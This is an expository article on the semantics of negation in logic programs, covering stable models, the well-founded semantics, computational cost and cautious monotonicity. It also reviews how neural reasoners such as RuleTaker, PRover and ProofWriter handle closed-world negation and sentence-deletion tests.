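The clerk who applied the library's rules in the wrong order listed Ann as a member who owed a fine, was suspended and was allowed to borrow. If we take that list as our guess, the reduct omits the borrowing rule, because the guess contains "Ann is suspended". The suspension rule becomes "Ann is suspended if she owes a fine". From the reduct we can conclude that Ann is a member, owes a fine and is suspended, but not that she may borrow, so the guess is not stable. If we remove "Ann may borrow" from the guess, the reduct stays the same and its conclusions match the guess. The new guess is the only stable model, and it agrees with the layered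 evaluation, as the only stable model of a stratified theory always does.

For "*p* if *p*", the guess that contains *p* fails because the reduct is the rule itself, which produces nothing. François Fages proved in general that a model is stable exactly when each of its true statements has a justification that does not lead back to that statement. So once Bob's fine is gone, neither he nor Ann is suspended in the only stable model. Fages also showed that the stable models can differ from the models of Clark's completion only in theories that have loops without a "not".

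Gelfond and Lifschitz took the idea from Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, which describes agents that reflect on their own beliefs. Quoting Moore, they describe stable models as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". On this reading, "not suspended" means that the agent has no grounds to believe that the person is suspended. Under Clark's definition, it means that the person really is not suspended, because the rules define suspension completely.

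A theory may have several stable models or none, so answering questions also requires a convention. A credulous answer accepts a statement if it is true in at least one stable model, and a skeptical answer accepts it only if it is true in all of them. The choice matters in law and regulation, as Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not What You Meant*, a study of whether language models can follow a specified reading of "not". Someone may be entitled to a benefit under one admissible reading of a rulebook but not under another.

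#### A deletion that leaves two models

Eve and Frank share the library's front desk. Let *e* stand for "Eve is at the desk" and *f* for "Frank is at the desk". The theory has one fact and two rules:

- *f*
- *e* if not *f*
- *f* if not *e*

The fact *f* belongs to every reduct, so every stable model must contain it. Its presence removes the rule for *e*, so the only stable model is {*f*}, in which Eve is not at the desk.

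If we delete the fact *f*, the two rules remain. For the guess {*f*}, the reduct loses the rule for *e*, and the rule for *f* becomes the plain fact *f*, so the reduct produces exactly {*f*}, which matches the guess. The same argument works for {*e*}. The empty guess fails because its reduct produces both *e* and *f*, and the guess {*e*, *f*} fails because its reduct produces neither.

*e* was false before the deletion and is now true in one of the two stable models, so a credulous reader gains a new conclusion. A skeptical reader loses both "Frank is at the desk" and "Eve is not at the desk" and can gain nothing. Since {*f*} is still one of the two models, anything true in both was already true before the deletion.

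A deletion can also reduce two stable models to one. Gelfond and Lifschitz discuss a rule for games in which a player who cannot move loses: a position is winning if there is a move from it to a position that is not winning. Suppose the only moves are from position 1 to position 2 and back again. There are two stable models, one in which position 1 is winning and one in which position 2 is. Deleting the move from 2 to 1 leaves a single model, in which position 1 is winning because the opponent cannot move from position 2. "Position 1 is winning" therefore becomes a skeptical conclusion.

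#### A deletion that leaves no model

A librarian plans a catalogue of all the catalogues that do not list themselves. Let *p* stand for "The new catalogue lists itself" and *s* for "The librarian has dropped the plan". The theory again has one fact:

- *s*
- *p* if not *p* and not *s*

Every stable model must contain *s*, which removes the rule, so the only one is {*s*}. The catalogue does not list itself.

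If we delete *s*, only the rule is left. A guess without *p* or *s* turns the rule into the fact *p*, which the guess does not contain. A guess with *p* or *s* removes the rule, leaving an empty reduct that produces nothing. No guess matches what its reduct produces, so the theory has no stable model. A credulous reader accepts no statement. A skeptical reader must accept every statement, because each is vacuously true in all stable models when there are none. So deleting *s* makes this reader accept *p*, along with "not *p*" and *s* itself.

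Deleting *s* can also change conclusions unrelated to catalogues. If the theory includes the library's rules and Ann's membership, the deletion makes a skeptical reader accept both that Ann may borrow and that she may not, even though no path leads from *s* to "Ann may borrow". For stratified theories, the sign rule guarantees that deleting a premise has no effect on a conclusion if no path leads from the premise to it. This example shows that the guarantee does not extend to stable models in general.

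Programmers use this behaviour in answer set programming, where they write a theory whose stable models are the solutions to a problem. For example, a theory for the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard has 92 stable models. A rule such as "*p* if not *p* and not *s*", where *p* has no other rule, excludes every solution that lacks *s*. If the theory has no stable model, the problem has no solution. Skeptical answers cause trouble only when someone expects the theory to describe a real situation.

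### The well-founded semantics

*The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) proposed a definition that always gives exactly one result. A statement may be true, false or undefined, and a local paradox makes only the statements that depend on it undefined.

One way to compute the result, which Van Gelder worked out, uses the same function Γ as stable models do. A larger guess removes more rules from the reduct and therefore leads to fewer conclusions. If a guess contains too little, Γ gives too much, and the reverse. The calculation makes use of this by alternating between the two:

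1. Start with the empty set, which certainly contains nothing false.
2. Apply Γ. The result is an overestimate, which contains everything that could still be true.
3. Apply Γ to the overestimate. The result is an underestimate, which contains only statements that are certainly true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new underestimate until neither set changes.

The underestimates grow and the overestimates shrink. At the end, everything in the underestimate is true, everything outside the overestimate is false, and the rest is undefined.

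With M and O in the library's records, the first overestimate contains both facts, Ann's suspension and her permission to borrow. The reduct for this set omits the borrowing rule, so the underestimate contains only the two facts and the suspension. Applying Γ once more gives the same set, so nothing remains undefined, and Ann may not borrow. When every statement gets a definite value, the result is also the theory's only stable model.

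In the front-desk theory, the first overestimate is {*e*, *f*}. With the fact *f*, the next underestimate is {*f*}, and the calculation ends with Frank at the desk and Eve absent. Without the fact, the next underestimate is empty, and the overestimate after it is {*e*, *f*} again. Deleting the fact therefore changes *e* from false to undefined and *f* from true to undefined.

With the fact *s*, the catalogue theory makes *s* true and *p* false. Without it, the overestimate is {*p*} and the underestimate is empty, so *s* is false and *p* is undefined. Deleting *s* does not affect Ann's permission to borrow, because none of the library's rules depend on the catalogue.

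The table gives the answers after each deletion. Before the deletions, *e* and *p* were false under every definition in it.

| Definition | Is *e* true after deleting *f*? | Is *p* true after deleting *s*? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption, with rules read classically | Contradiction: everything follows | Contradiction: everything follows |
| Clark's completion | Not settled | Contradiction: everything follows |
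| SLDNF search | No answer: the search never ends | No answer: the search never ends |
| Stable models, credulous | Yes | No |
| Stable models, skeptical | No | Yes, because there are no models |
| Well-founded semantics | Undefined | Undefined |

(The SLDNF search for *p* in the full catalogue theory ends only if it tests "not *s*" before "not *p*". Prolog takes conditions from left to right, so with the rule as written it would not finish there either.)

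Under the well-founded semantics, both positions are undefined in the game with moves in both directions. This fits the game better than two stable models do, since the players can move back and forth forever and neither one loses. At the front desk, the well-founded semantics seems too cautious. Suppose we add two rules, one saying that the library is open if Eve is at the desk and the other that it is open if Frank is. Once the fact *f* is removed, the library is open in both stable models, so a skeptical reader concludes that it is open. Under the well-founded semantics this is undefined, because each rule depends on an undefined condition and the calculation does not reason by cases. Apt and Bol use a theory of this form to show the drawback, and they list several extensions designed to infer more. Their 1994 survey reports no general agreement on which model of an unstratified theory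 is standard. In 2026, Bao and colleagues still treat the SLDNF, well-founded, credulous and skeptical readings as separate. All of these agree when a theory has no cycles.

### How much the answers cost to compute

Layered evaluation takes linear time, but without stratification the running time depends on the definition used. *Data Conflict Resolution Using Trust Mappings* (2010) lists the standard results for stable models. Deciding whether a theory has a stable model is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. Deciding whether a statement is true in all of a theory's stable models is co-NP-complete, the counterpart for questions where one counterexample proves the answer is "no".

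Checking one guess is easy because it takes one reduct and one round of ordinary inference, but *n* basic facts allow 2ⁿ guesses. A polynomial-time method that always either found a stable model or established that there was none would prove that P equals NP.

Questions about Clark's completion are also co-NP-complete, according to Marek, and those about Minker's version of the closed-world assumption are one level harder. But the well-founded semantics can be computed in polynomial time. Each round settles at least one more statement or ends the calculation, so *n* statements need at most about *n* rounds.

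| Definition | Cost for a stratified theory | Cost for an unstratified theory |
|---|---|---|
| Layered evaluation | Linear | Does not apply |
| Clark's completion | co-NP in general | co-NP-complete |
| Stable models, skeptical | Linear | co-NP-complete |
| Well-founded semantics | Linear | Polynomial |

These results assume a finite number of individuals. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues survey many more results in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, mainly for theories where a computer can always work out the answer. If rules can form new names without end, such as "the successor of the successor of 0", no algorithm can decide in every case whether a stable model exists. *Stable models and an alternative logic programming paradigm* classifies this problem as far harder than ordinary undecidable ones.

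A stratified theory stays stratified when a sentence is deleted, because deletion can remove arrows from the dependency graph but cannot add any, so it cannot create a cycle through a "not". Testing every single-sentence deletion therefore takes one quick evaluation per sentence, and each has a definite result. There is no such guarantee for an unstratified theory, as the front desk and catalogue examples show.

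### Redundant facts

In classical logic, adding a theory's conclusion to its premises doesn't change what else follows. The corresponding property for non-monotonic inference is cautious monotonicity: if *A* and *L* both follow from *T*, then *L* also follows from *T* together with *A*. Without this property, deleting a fact can create a new conclusion even though the fact still follows from the rest of the theory. Dix compared the definitions by properties of this kind rather than by intuitions about examples.

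Reiter's closed-world assumption is cautiously monotonic as long as it does not lead to a contradiction. Any basic fact that holds under it already followed from the theory, so adding that fact doesn't change which statements are unproved. But when Ann's membership and the borrowing rule produced a contradiction, everything followed, including "Ann may borrow". Adding that sentence as a fact removes the contradiction, because the rule is then satisfied without Ann being suspended. As a result, "Ann is suspended", which had followed from the contradiction, no longer follows.

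Clark's completion can lose conclusions even without a contradiction. Dix proved this with five rules, but three are enough:

- *p* if not *p*
- *p* if *r*
- *r* if *r*

If *r* were false, the completion would reduce to "*p* if and only if not *p*". So *r* must be true, and then *p* is true as well. If *p* is added as a fact, *r* no longer has to be true, so it stops being a conclusion. Deleting this redundant fact makes *r* a conclusion again, even though the theory's only evidence for *r* is the rule that *r* holds if *r* does. Fitting's three-valued reading does not have this defect.

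Skeptical answers from stable models have a similar weakness. Take the two front-desk rules without the fact *f*, and add two rules about the till:

- The till is locked if Eve is not at the desk.
- The till is locked if it is not locked.

The last rule excludes every model in which the till is unlocked. The till can be locked only if Eve is away, so the single stable model has Frank at the desk and the till locked. If we add "The till is locked" as a fact, there is a second stable model, with Eve at the desk instead of Frank, so "Frank is at the desk" no longer follows skeptically. Deleting the added fact restores that conclusion, although the till is locked either way.

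For the completion and for skeptical answers, adding a conclusion as a fact can remove other conclusions but not create any, because every model of the original theory is still a model and others may be added. A simpler example shows that credulous answers can lose conclusions too. With only the two front-desk rules, *e* and *f* are each true in some stable model, but adding *e* as a fact eliminates the model that contains *f*.

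Under the well-founded semantics, adding a true conclusion to a theory as a fact doesn't change any answers. The conclusion already belongs to every overestimate and eventually enters the underestimates, so adding it can only make the calculation finish sooner. Apt and Bol report that one proposed extension, GWFS, lacks cautious monotonicity, so adding a true conclusion there can remove other conclusions. For stratified theories, the well-founded semantics agrees with the layered evaluation, so deleting a fact that still follows from the rest leaves every answer unchanged.

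## How are neural question-answering systems trained on closed-world theories?

Researchers use a conventional reasoning program to answer questions about thousands of random theories, translate the theories into English, and train a neural network to give the same answers. Clark and colleagues introduced this method with RuleTaker in 2020. Their networks receive a theory and a question, but no statement of the closed-world assumption or of negation as failure, so they can learn these conventions only from the answers in the training data.

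### From random theories to labelled questions

The RuleTaker generator works as follows:

1. Draw a random theory in logical notation, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Some theories describe people ("Bob is big"), and others describe animals and how they relate to each other ("The cat chases the dog"). Each rule has one or two conditions.
2. For half of the data, allow "not". Each fact, condition and conclusion is then negative with a probability of 20%.
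3. Apply the rules layer by layer until nothing new follows, reading "not" in a condition as negation as failure. Record every conclusion with its proofs.
4. Discard the theory if it is unstratified or inconsistent, or if none of its conclusions needs a long enough chain of rules.
5. Choose questions, some from what the theory implies and some from what it leaves unproved.
6. Put everything into English with fixed templates, such as "All rough people are green".

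If one and two conditions are equally likely, about 28% of the rules drawn in step 2 have at least one "not" condition.

One of the published theories is about a cat, a dog, a rabbit and a bald eagle, and includes the fact that the rabbit eats the bald eagle. Under one rule, anyone who eats the bald eagle and does not eat the rabbit is furry. Under another, anyone furry likes the cat. Nothing in the theory implies that the rabbit eats itself, so the rabbit is furry and likes the cat. The bald eagle does not eat itself either, so nothing makes it furry, and "The bald eagle likes the cat" has no proof.

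The generator makes four kinds of question from such results:

| Source of the question | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A proved statement | The rabbit likes the cat. | True |
| A proved statement, negated | The rabbit does not like the cat. | False |
| An unproved statement | The bald eagle likes the cat. | False |
| An unproved statement, negated | The bald eagle does not like the cat. | True |

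The four kinds are equally common, so half of the answers are true. Clark and colleagues added the last kind for diversity. Without it, every question containing "not" would be false in theories that don't contain "not", and a network could answer those questions without using the theory.

In the last two rows, the label depends on something missing. These questions use the direct route from the circuit example and occur throughout the data. The indirect route needs a "not" inside a rule, so it can occur only in the half of the data that allows such rules.

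Some of the resulting labels conflict with how people would ordinarily read the text. Clark and colleagues give the example of a theory that states only that a car without gas is not working. Their network predicts that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

### Accuracy by depth

The depth of a provable question is the number of rules applied one after another in its shortest proof. A question at depth 0 needs only a lookup, because the theory contains the answer as a fact. Clark and colleagues built five datasets with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Each has 100,000 questions, and no theory appears in both the training and test sets.

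The RuleTaker network was trained starting from RoBERTa, which had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text and from reading-comprehension questions used in examinations. RoBERTa is an encoder, which means it turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A special marker at the start of the input also gets an embedding, which serves as a summary of the whole input. The RuleTaker network reduces this summary to a single number and answers "true" if the number is positive.

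The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test questions of the deepest dataset.

| Depth of question | Trained to depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
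| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| All | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

Every network scored at least 99% on test questions from its own dataset. The network trained to depth 3 did almost as well on deeper questions, scoring 97.6% at depth 5, but the network trained only to depth 2 did not. The lookup-only network did worse than guessing on deep questions because it answered "false" to nearly everything not stated outright.

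Earlier training on ordinary text accounts for part of this success. When Clark and colleagues replaced every word in the depth-3 dataset with a different random word, RoBERTa scored 83.3% after training, against 99.3% on the original. They also paid people to rewrite theories in freer English. The network trained to depth 5 scored 66.6% on these, and one trained on similar rewordings scored 98.8%. None of the rewritten theories contained negation, so the experiment did not test negation as failure in natural wording.

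### Birds and circuits

Clark and colleagues also tested the networks on hand-written theories without further training. Two test sets, Birds1 and Birds2, use different wordings of Sergot's bird puzzle. Four others describe electrical circuits of increasing complexity.

One of the Birds questions is whether Colin can fly. The theory contains two facts about him, that he is a bird and that he is wounded. His wound makes him abnormal and also implies that he cannot fly, so the answer is "false".

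If we delete "Colin is wounded", neither rule about the wounded applies to him. Ostriches are abnormal too, but no fact or rule implies that Colin is an ostrich. We therefore cannot prove him abnormal, so the rule for normal birds applies and Colin can fly. "Colin is wounded" is a blocking sentence, one whose deletion alone changes the answer from false to true. Deleting it removes the support for both "Colin is abnormal" and "Colin cannot fly", so it causes no contradiction, unlike deleting the rule that makes wounded birds abnormal.

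Dave is also wounded, but the same deletion would not let him fly, because nothing in the theory implies that he is a bird. Arthur can fly with or without the premise "Arthur is not wounded."

All forty questions in each Birds set concern the complete theory, so the scores below do not show whether a network would change its answer about Colin after the deletion. The circuit sets contain many combinations of facts. Some probably describe the same circuit with and without a blocking fact, such as a flat battery, but Clark and colleagues published only overall percentages.

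| Test set | Questions | Lookup only | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds1 | 40 | 80.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Birds2 | 40 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Electricity1 | 162 | 77.8 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Electricity2 | 180 | 70.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Electricity3 | 624 | 80.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Electricity4 | 4,224 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

The networks trained on reasoning clearly beat the lookup-only network on the first five sets but do worse on Electricity4, mainly because of a kind of question that is rare in their training data. Electricity4 contains four fifths of all the questions, so it largely determines the average over the six sets. On that average, the lookup-only network scores about 89% and the network trained to depth 5 scores 80%.

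### PRover and its single node for failure

A true-or-false answer doesn't show which sentences or failed proofs led to it. In *PROVER*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to produce a proof along with the answer. The proof is a graph whose nodes are facts and rules from the theory, with arrows from each fact or rule to the rule that uses it. One part of the network gives the answer, another selects the nodes, and a third selects the arrows. An optimisation program then picks the most probable set of arrows that forms a connected graph and meets the constraints on proofs, such as having no arrows between two facts.

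When a "not" condition holds, there is no sentence to use as its node, so the graph uses a special node labelled NAF. The network computes an ordinary node's embedding by averaging over the words of its sentence, but it computes the NAF node's embedding from the summary of the whole input. Saha and colleagues reason that this summary reflects everything the theory can prove, so a function of it can represent everything the theory cannot prove.

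A proof may depend on failing to prove several different statements, but the RuleTaker data label every such failure "NAF", and PRover merges them into one node. If a rule has two "not" conditions, the proof graph represents both with the same node.

The NAF node also has no incoming arrows, so the graph omits the reasons for a failure. Suppose Ann is a member of the library and has a disputed fine. The graph for "Ann may borrow" contains her membership, the borrowing rule and NAF. It omits the fact that she disputes the fine, even though deleting that fact from the theory would change the answer to false.

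PRover answered 99.3% of the questions in the deepest dataset correctly, about the same as RuleTaker. It produced an exactly correct proof for 87.1% of all questions and 65.1% of those at depth 5. Exact match is a strict standard for long proofs. On average, PRover got six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof right.

Saha and colleagues also tried giving the NAF node a random embedding that stayed fixed during training. Proof accuracy fell to 81.7%, but answer accuracy stayed about the same, at 99.5%. The learned embedding thus helps PRover place the node correctly in its proofs but has little effect on answer accuracy.

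According to Saha and colleagues, NAF accounts for 9% of the data, so a network that got all of those cases wrong could not reach 99%. But a network could get most of them right while ignoring "not" conditions, because a NAF node appears in a successful proof only where the condition holds. In the published question about the rabbit, for example, the answer would be the same if the rule did not mention eating the rabbit. A rule whose "not" condition fails, as it does for Colin, is a better test, but neither the RuleTaker nor the PRover results include a separate score for such rules.

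### ProofWriter's two versions of the data

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) replaced the encoder with T5, a network that generates text, and trained it to write out proofs. An unproved fact can be an end point of a proof, as in PRover, but ProofWriter gives each one its own label and sentence, such as "The bald eagle is not kind". A reader can therefore see which failures the proof relies on, but still not why the searches failed.

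Tafjord and colleagues also produced two new versions of the RuleTaker data. The closed-world version keeps negation as failure and has no negative facts or negative conclusions. The open-world version allows both, reads every "not" as explicit negation, and adds the answer "unknown". Applied to the bird puzzle, the two conventions give these results:

| Question | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
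| Can Arthur fly? | True | Unknown |
| Can Colin fly? | False | False |
| Can Colin fly, once "Colin is wounded" is deleted? | True | Unknown |

In the open world, Arthur's ability to fly is unknown because no sentence implies that he is not abnormal. The open-world version is monotonic because each rule applies only when the theory states or implies all its conditions, including the negative ones. Deleting a sentence can only change an answer from "true" or "false" to "unknown".

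This affects another task in the same paper, finding a single missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. Tafjord and colleagues set it only for the open-world data, where adding a sentence is the only way to make a statement provable. In a closed world, deleting a sentence can also do this, so one could also ask which sentence to delete. Their network found exactly the right set of facts for 93.5% of the open-world questions on the deepest theories.

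#### Repairs to the original data

An appendix to *ProofWriter* lists three faults in the original theories with negation. The first is that some contained negative facts and negative conclusions, which Tafjord and colleagues call redundant under the closed-world assumption. They are redundant in the bird puzzle, where Arthur can still fly without them and Bill, Colin and Dave still cannot. However, deleting the rule that makes wounded birds abnormal causes a contradiction if they are present, but lets Colin fly if they have been removed.

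The second fault concerns rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which depend on who counts as "someone". Suppose the theory states that Anne and Bob are blue and that Carl is cold. Carl is not blue, so Bob is happy. If the list of people comes from the theory's sentences, deleting "Carl is cold" removes Carl from the list, and Bob is no longer happy, even though no rule mentions being cold. The sign rule would miss this effect because it assumes a fixed list of people.

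The third was a bug in the stratification checker, which let through a few theories that may have more than one valid set of answers. The notes to allenai's *ruletaker*, a later version of the generator from Clark and Tafjord's institute, confirm this. The new version reports an error for those theories and otherwise gives the same answers as the original. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated all the theories with negation for their own datasets.

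#### One conclusion at a time

ProofWriter comes in two forms. The all-at-once form writes the answer and the whole proof together. The iterative form writes a conclusion that follows by one rule, adds it to the theory, and repeats until it finds nothing more. It then looks for the question among the conclusions. If neither the question nor its negation is there, a positive question counts as false in a closed world.

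This resembles the layered evaluation, but Tafjord and colleagues describe no step that makes the network finish one layer before starting the next. The network could therefore make the same mistake as the clerk who applied the library's rules in the wrong order. If it concluded that Ann may borrow before her suspension appeared, that conclusion would stay in the theory.

The order of the training examples does not prevent this mistake. Each conclusion comes after the ones its proof uses, but "not suspended" is an end point of the proof, so no other conclusion has to come before it. However, the training examples contain only conclusions that hold in the finished theory. To imitate them, the network has to work out whether a suspension would follow later, so a single step with a "not" condition can take as much reasoning as a whole question.

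Premature conclusions were rare. The iterative form produced exactly the right set of conclusions for 98.8% of the closed-world theories in a test set with depths up to 3, and for 93.9% in the depth-5 set, so premature conclusions affected at most 1.2% and 6.1% of them. On open-world theories, where this mistake cannot occur, the scores were 99.0% and 94.8%.

The difference is larger for proofs. At depth 4, the iterative form gave a correct proof for 88.9% of closed-world questions and 96.5% of open-world ones. Negation as failure may be the cause, but Tafjord and colleagues do not report separate scores for proofs that use it. They note that one cannot fully check such a proof step by step, because confirming that a fact is unprovable requires the whole theory.

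On the original data, ProofWriter's all-at-once form produced more correct proofs than PRover at every depth. The table also includes PRobr. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this model, which links PRover's answers more closely to its proofs but keeps the single NAF node. The figures are percentages of questions with both a correct answer and an exactly correct proof.

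| Depth | PRover | PRobr | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 72.4 | 76.1 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 86.4 |
| All | 87.1 | 88.8 | 96.2 |

ProofWriter's advantage may owe something to size. Its main version has 11 billion parameters, and PRover has about 355 million.

The iterative form was also the most accurate on the hand-written theories, answering 97.0% of the Birds and Electricity questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for PRover and 85.5% for the all-at-once form. Of the three, only the iterative form beat the lookup-only network's average of about 89%.

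### After fine-tuned encoders

Qu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning*, still used the RoBERTa encoder and a single NAF node, but built the proof backwards from the question. Their network first predicts whether the question has a proof. If it predicts that there is none, it builds only a chain of rules to show where the search fails.

General-purpose language models have since replaced these systems in most research on reasoning from written rules. Like ProofWriter, they generate text, but they can answer without any training on closed-world theories by following instructions in the prompt. A RuleTaker network learns from its training labels to treat every unproved statement as false. A general-purpose model without that training needs another source for its convention about missing information. It may receive the same theory with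 an instruction to assume a closed world or an open one, or with no instruction at all.

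## Can a trained model tell which sentences its answer depends on?

A trained model can largely tell which sentences its answer depends on if the theory contains no negation. Clark and colleagues deleted sentences from theories one at a time and checked whether the RuleTaker network changed its answer when it should. They left out every theory with negation, where deleting a sentence can also change the correct answer from false to true. The main tests since then do not cover that case either.

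### The removal test

The test used about 10,000 questions, the half of the deepest dataset's test set whose theories contain no "not". Of these, 5,904 were provable, and their theories had about 19 sentences each. For every provable question, Clark and colleagues deleted each sentence of the theory in turn and asked the question again, which gave 113,978 shortened theories.

A sentence is critical if deleting it alone turns a true answer false. The deleted sentence was critical in 20,746 of the shortened theories, or about 3.5 per question. It was irrelevant in the other 93,232, so the answer should have stayed true.

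| Theory | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.4 |
| An irrelevant sentence deleted | 99.6 |
| A critical sentence deleted | 81.2 |
| All deletions together | 96.3 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always answered "true" would get 81.8% of the same questions right. The figure for critical sentences is more informative. In 197 of those cases, the network had wrongly answered "false" even with the complete theory. In the other 20,549, its answer changed from true to false 16,654 times (81%) and stayed true 3,895 times. A conventional reasoning program would have changed its answer every time.

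The network does much worse after a critical deletion than on ordinary unproved questions, probably because the deletion leaves everything the proof needs except one sentence. The proof of a randomly chosen false statement may be missing several.

The network doesn't output the sentences it relies on, so Clark and colleagues inferred them by counting a sentence as important if deleting it changed the network's answer. They then compared these sentences with the truly critical ones. Of the inferred sentences, 98.7% were critical (precision), and the method found 86.9% of the critical sentences (recall). The two sets matched exactly for over 70% of the questions.

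Recall is higher than 81% because it is averaged over questions, so a question with one critical sentence counts as much as a question with six. The gap suggests that the network missed a larger share of the critical sentences when there were many of them, as in long proofs.

One of the published examples asks whether the lion visits the rabbit. It does, because the lion is red, red things are young, the lion is also cold, and anything cold and young visits the rabbit. The network's answer changed when any one of these four sentences was removed, but not when any other sentence was. Another example asks whether the squirrel is green, which depends on five sentences. The lion eats the squirrel, which makes the lion rough and therefore young. The lion also sees the squirrel, and if something young sees the squirrel, the squirrel is green. The network's answer changed for only two of these five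 sentences, and also for a rule the proof doesn't use.

### What breaks when a theory contains "not"

Clark and colleagues left out theories with negation because such theories are non-monotonic. They explain in a footnote that "removing a sentence may cause a fact to become true", which complicates the definition of a critical sentence.

Under the definition Clark and colleagues used, a sentence in a theory without "not" is critical exactly when every proof of the answer uses it. Deleting a sentence removes only the proofs that use it, so the answer stays provable unless the sentence was in all of them. The dataset's generator had already recorded every proof of every provable statement, so they could find the critical sentences by checking those proofs, without re-evaluating the theory after each deletion.

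With negation, a sentence can be critical even if no proof uses it. In the library theory where Ann is a member, owes a fine and has a disputed fine, the only proof of "Ann may borrow" consists of her membership, the borrowing rule and the end point "not suspended". The table compares this proof with the effect of deleting each sentence.

| Sentence | In the proof? | Answer after deletion | Critical? |
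|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is a member | Yes | False | Yes |
| Borrowing rule | Yes | False | Yes |
| Ann has a disputed fine | No | False | **Yes** |
| Ann owes a fine | No | True | No |
| Suspension rule | No | True | No |

Someone who looked for critical sentences only in the proof would label the sentence about the disputed fine irrelevant. A network that correctly changed its answer when that sentence was deleted would then be marked wrong.

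A sentence can also appear in every proof without being critical. In the Electricity2 example, the only proof that the bulb glows uses "The circuit has a switch", yet the bulb still glows when that sentence is deleted, because the deletion makes a new proof possible.

Both problems concern answers that are true before any sentence is removed, so the definition would have needed changing even if removing a sentence could never make a false answer true. The remedy is to work out again what follows from each shortened theory. Layered evaluation is fast, so computing time was probably not the obstacle.

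### Blocking sentences

A blocking sentence is the counterpart of a critical sentence: deleting it alone turns a false answer true. When the library's only facts are that Ann is a member and that she owes a fine, "Ann may borrow" is false. Deleting either the fact that she owes a fine or the suspension rule would make it true, so both are blocking sentences.

A theory without "not" has no blocking sentences for a positive question, but it can have them for a negative one. Under the closed-world assumption, "Ann may not borrow" is false whenever "Ann may borrow" is true, so the sentences that are critical for one are blocking for the other. Clark and colleagues could therefore have tested some false-to-true changes without using theories with negation. However, they considered only the positive form of each statement and turned negative questions such as "The bald eagle does not like the cat"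 into positive ones.

Deleting sentences one at a time can miss what is blocking an answer. Suppose the library also has a rule that anyone with an overdue book is suspended, and Ann, a member, has both an undisputed fine and an overdue book. Either is enough to suspend her, so no single deletion lets her borrow, and the theory has no blocking sentence. But its six sentences form fifteen pairs, and deleting any one of four of those pairs does let her borrow. Each of the four contains the fine or the rule about fines, together with the overdue book or the rule about overdue books.

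Redundancy hides critical sentences in the same way. If a statement has two proofs with no sentence in common, neither proof contains a critical sentence, so the removal test classifies every deletion as irrelevant.

Catching every combination would require testing every set of sentences that could be deleted. A theory of 19 sentences has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 such sets, including the empty set. If all 5,904 provable questions had theories of this size, a complete test would involve about 3.1 billion shortened theories. Testing only pairs would be practical, since 19 sentences form 171 pairs, or about a million shortened theories across all the questions.

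In a theory without "not", a search can stop as soon as a positive answer becomes false, because deleting more sentences can't make it true again. If the theory contains "not", the search has to continue, because a later deletion can restore the answer, as it did for Ann.

The sign rule offers a different shortcut if no sentence has both odd and even paths to the question, which excludes theories like the staircase light. The method first deletes every sentence whose deletion can only help make the answer true. If the answer is still false, no set of deletions can make it true, because any other set leaves some of these sentences in place or removes sentences whose loss can only hurt. If the answer is now true, the method puts the sentences back one at a time, leaving out any that would make the answer false again. Each remaining deletion is needed to keep the answer true, and finding them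 takes at most one more evaluation per deleted sentence. For Ann, the method starts by deleting the fine, the book and both suspension rules. If it puts the facts back first, only the two rules stay deleted.

### Truth maintenance: recording what must be absent

In the 1970s, programs that solved problems by making assumptions had to work out what else to give up when an assumption failed. Jon Doyle, later a co-author of *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, built a truth maintenance system to do this. It stores the reasons for every belief, including what must not be believed for that belief to hold. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), a summary of the system, he stresses that these records let a program update its beliefs step by step when someone retracts a hypothesis, and identify the assumptions that support any belief.

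Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, describes how the records work. Each statement is either "in", which means that the system has a valid reason to believe it, or "out", which means that it has none. "Out" does not mean false. A reason consists of two lists, and it is valid if everything on one list is in and everything on the other is out. A basic fact has a reason with two empty lists, which is always valid. In this format, the library's rules give the following reasons:

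| Statement | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is suspended | Ann owes a fine | Ann has a disputed fine |
| Ann may borrow | Ann is a member | Ann is suspended |

The system also has to record why a statement is out. *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) restates Doyle's method using rules with "not". For each rule that could have produced an out statement, the system records one "spoiler", a condition that stops the rule from applying. With all three facts about Ann present, "Ann is suspended" is out, and its spoiler is the disputed fine.

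"Ann may borrow" depends on her membership being in and her suspension being out, and the suspension is out because the fine is disputed. Tracing the conclusion back through the records therefore finds both critical facts, her membership and the dispute, but not the fine itself. PRover's proof graph would stop at the NAF node and leave out the dispute.

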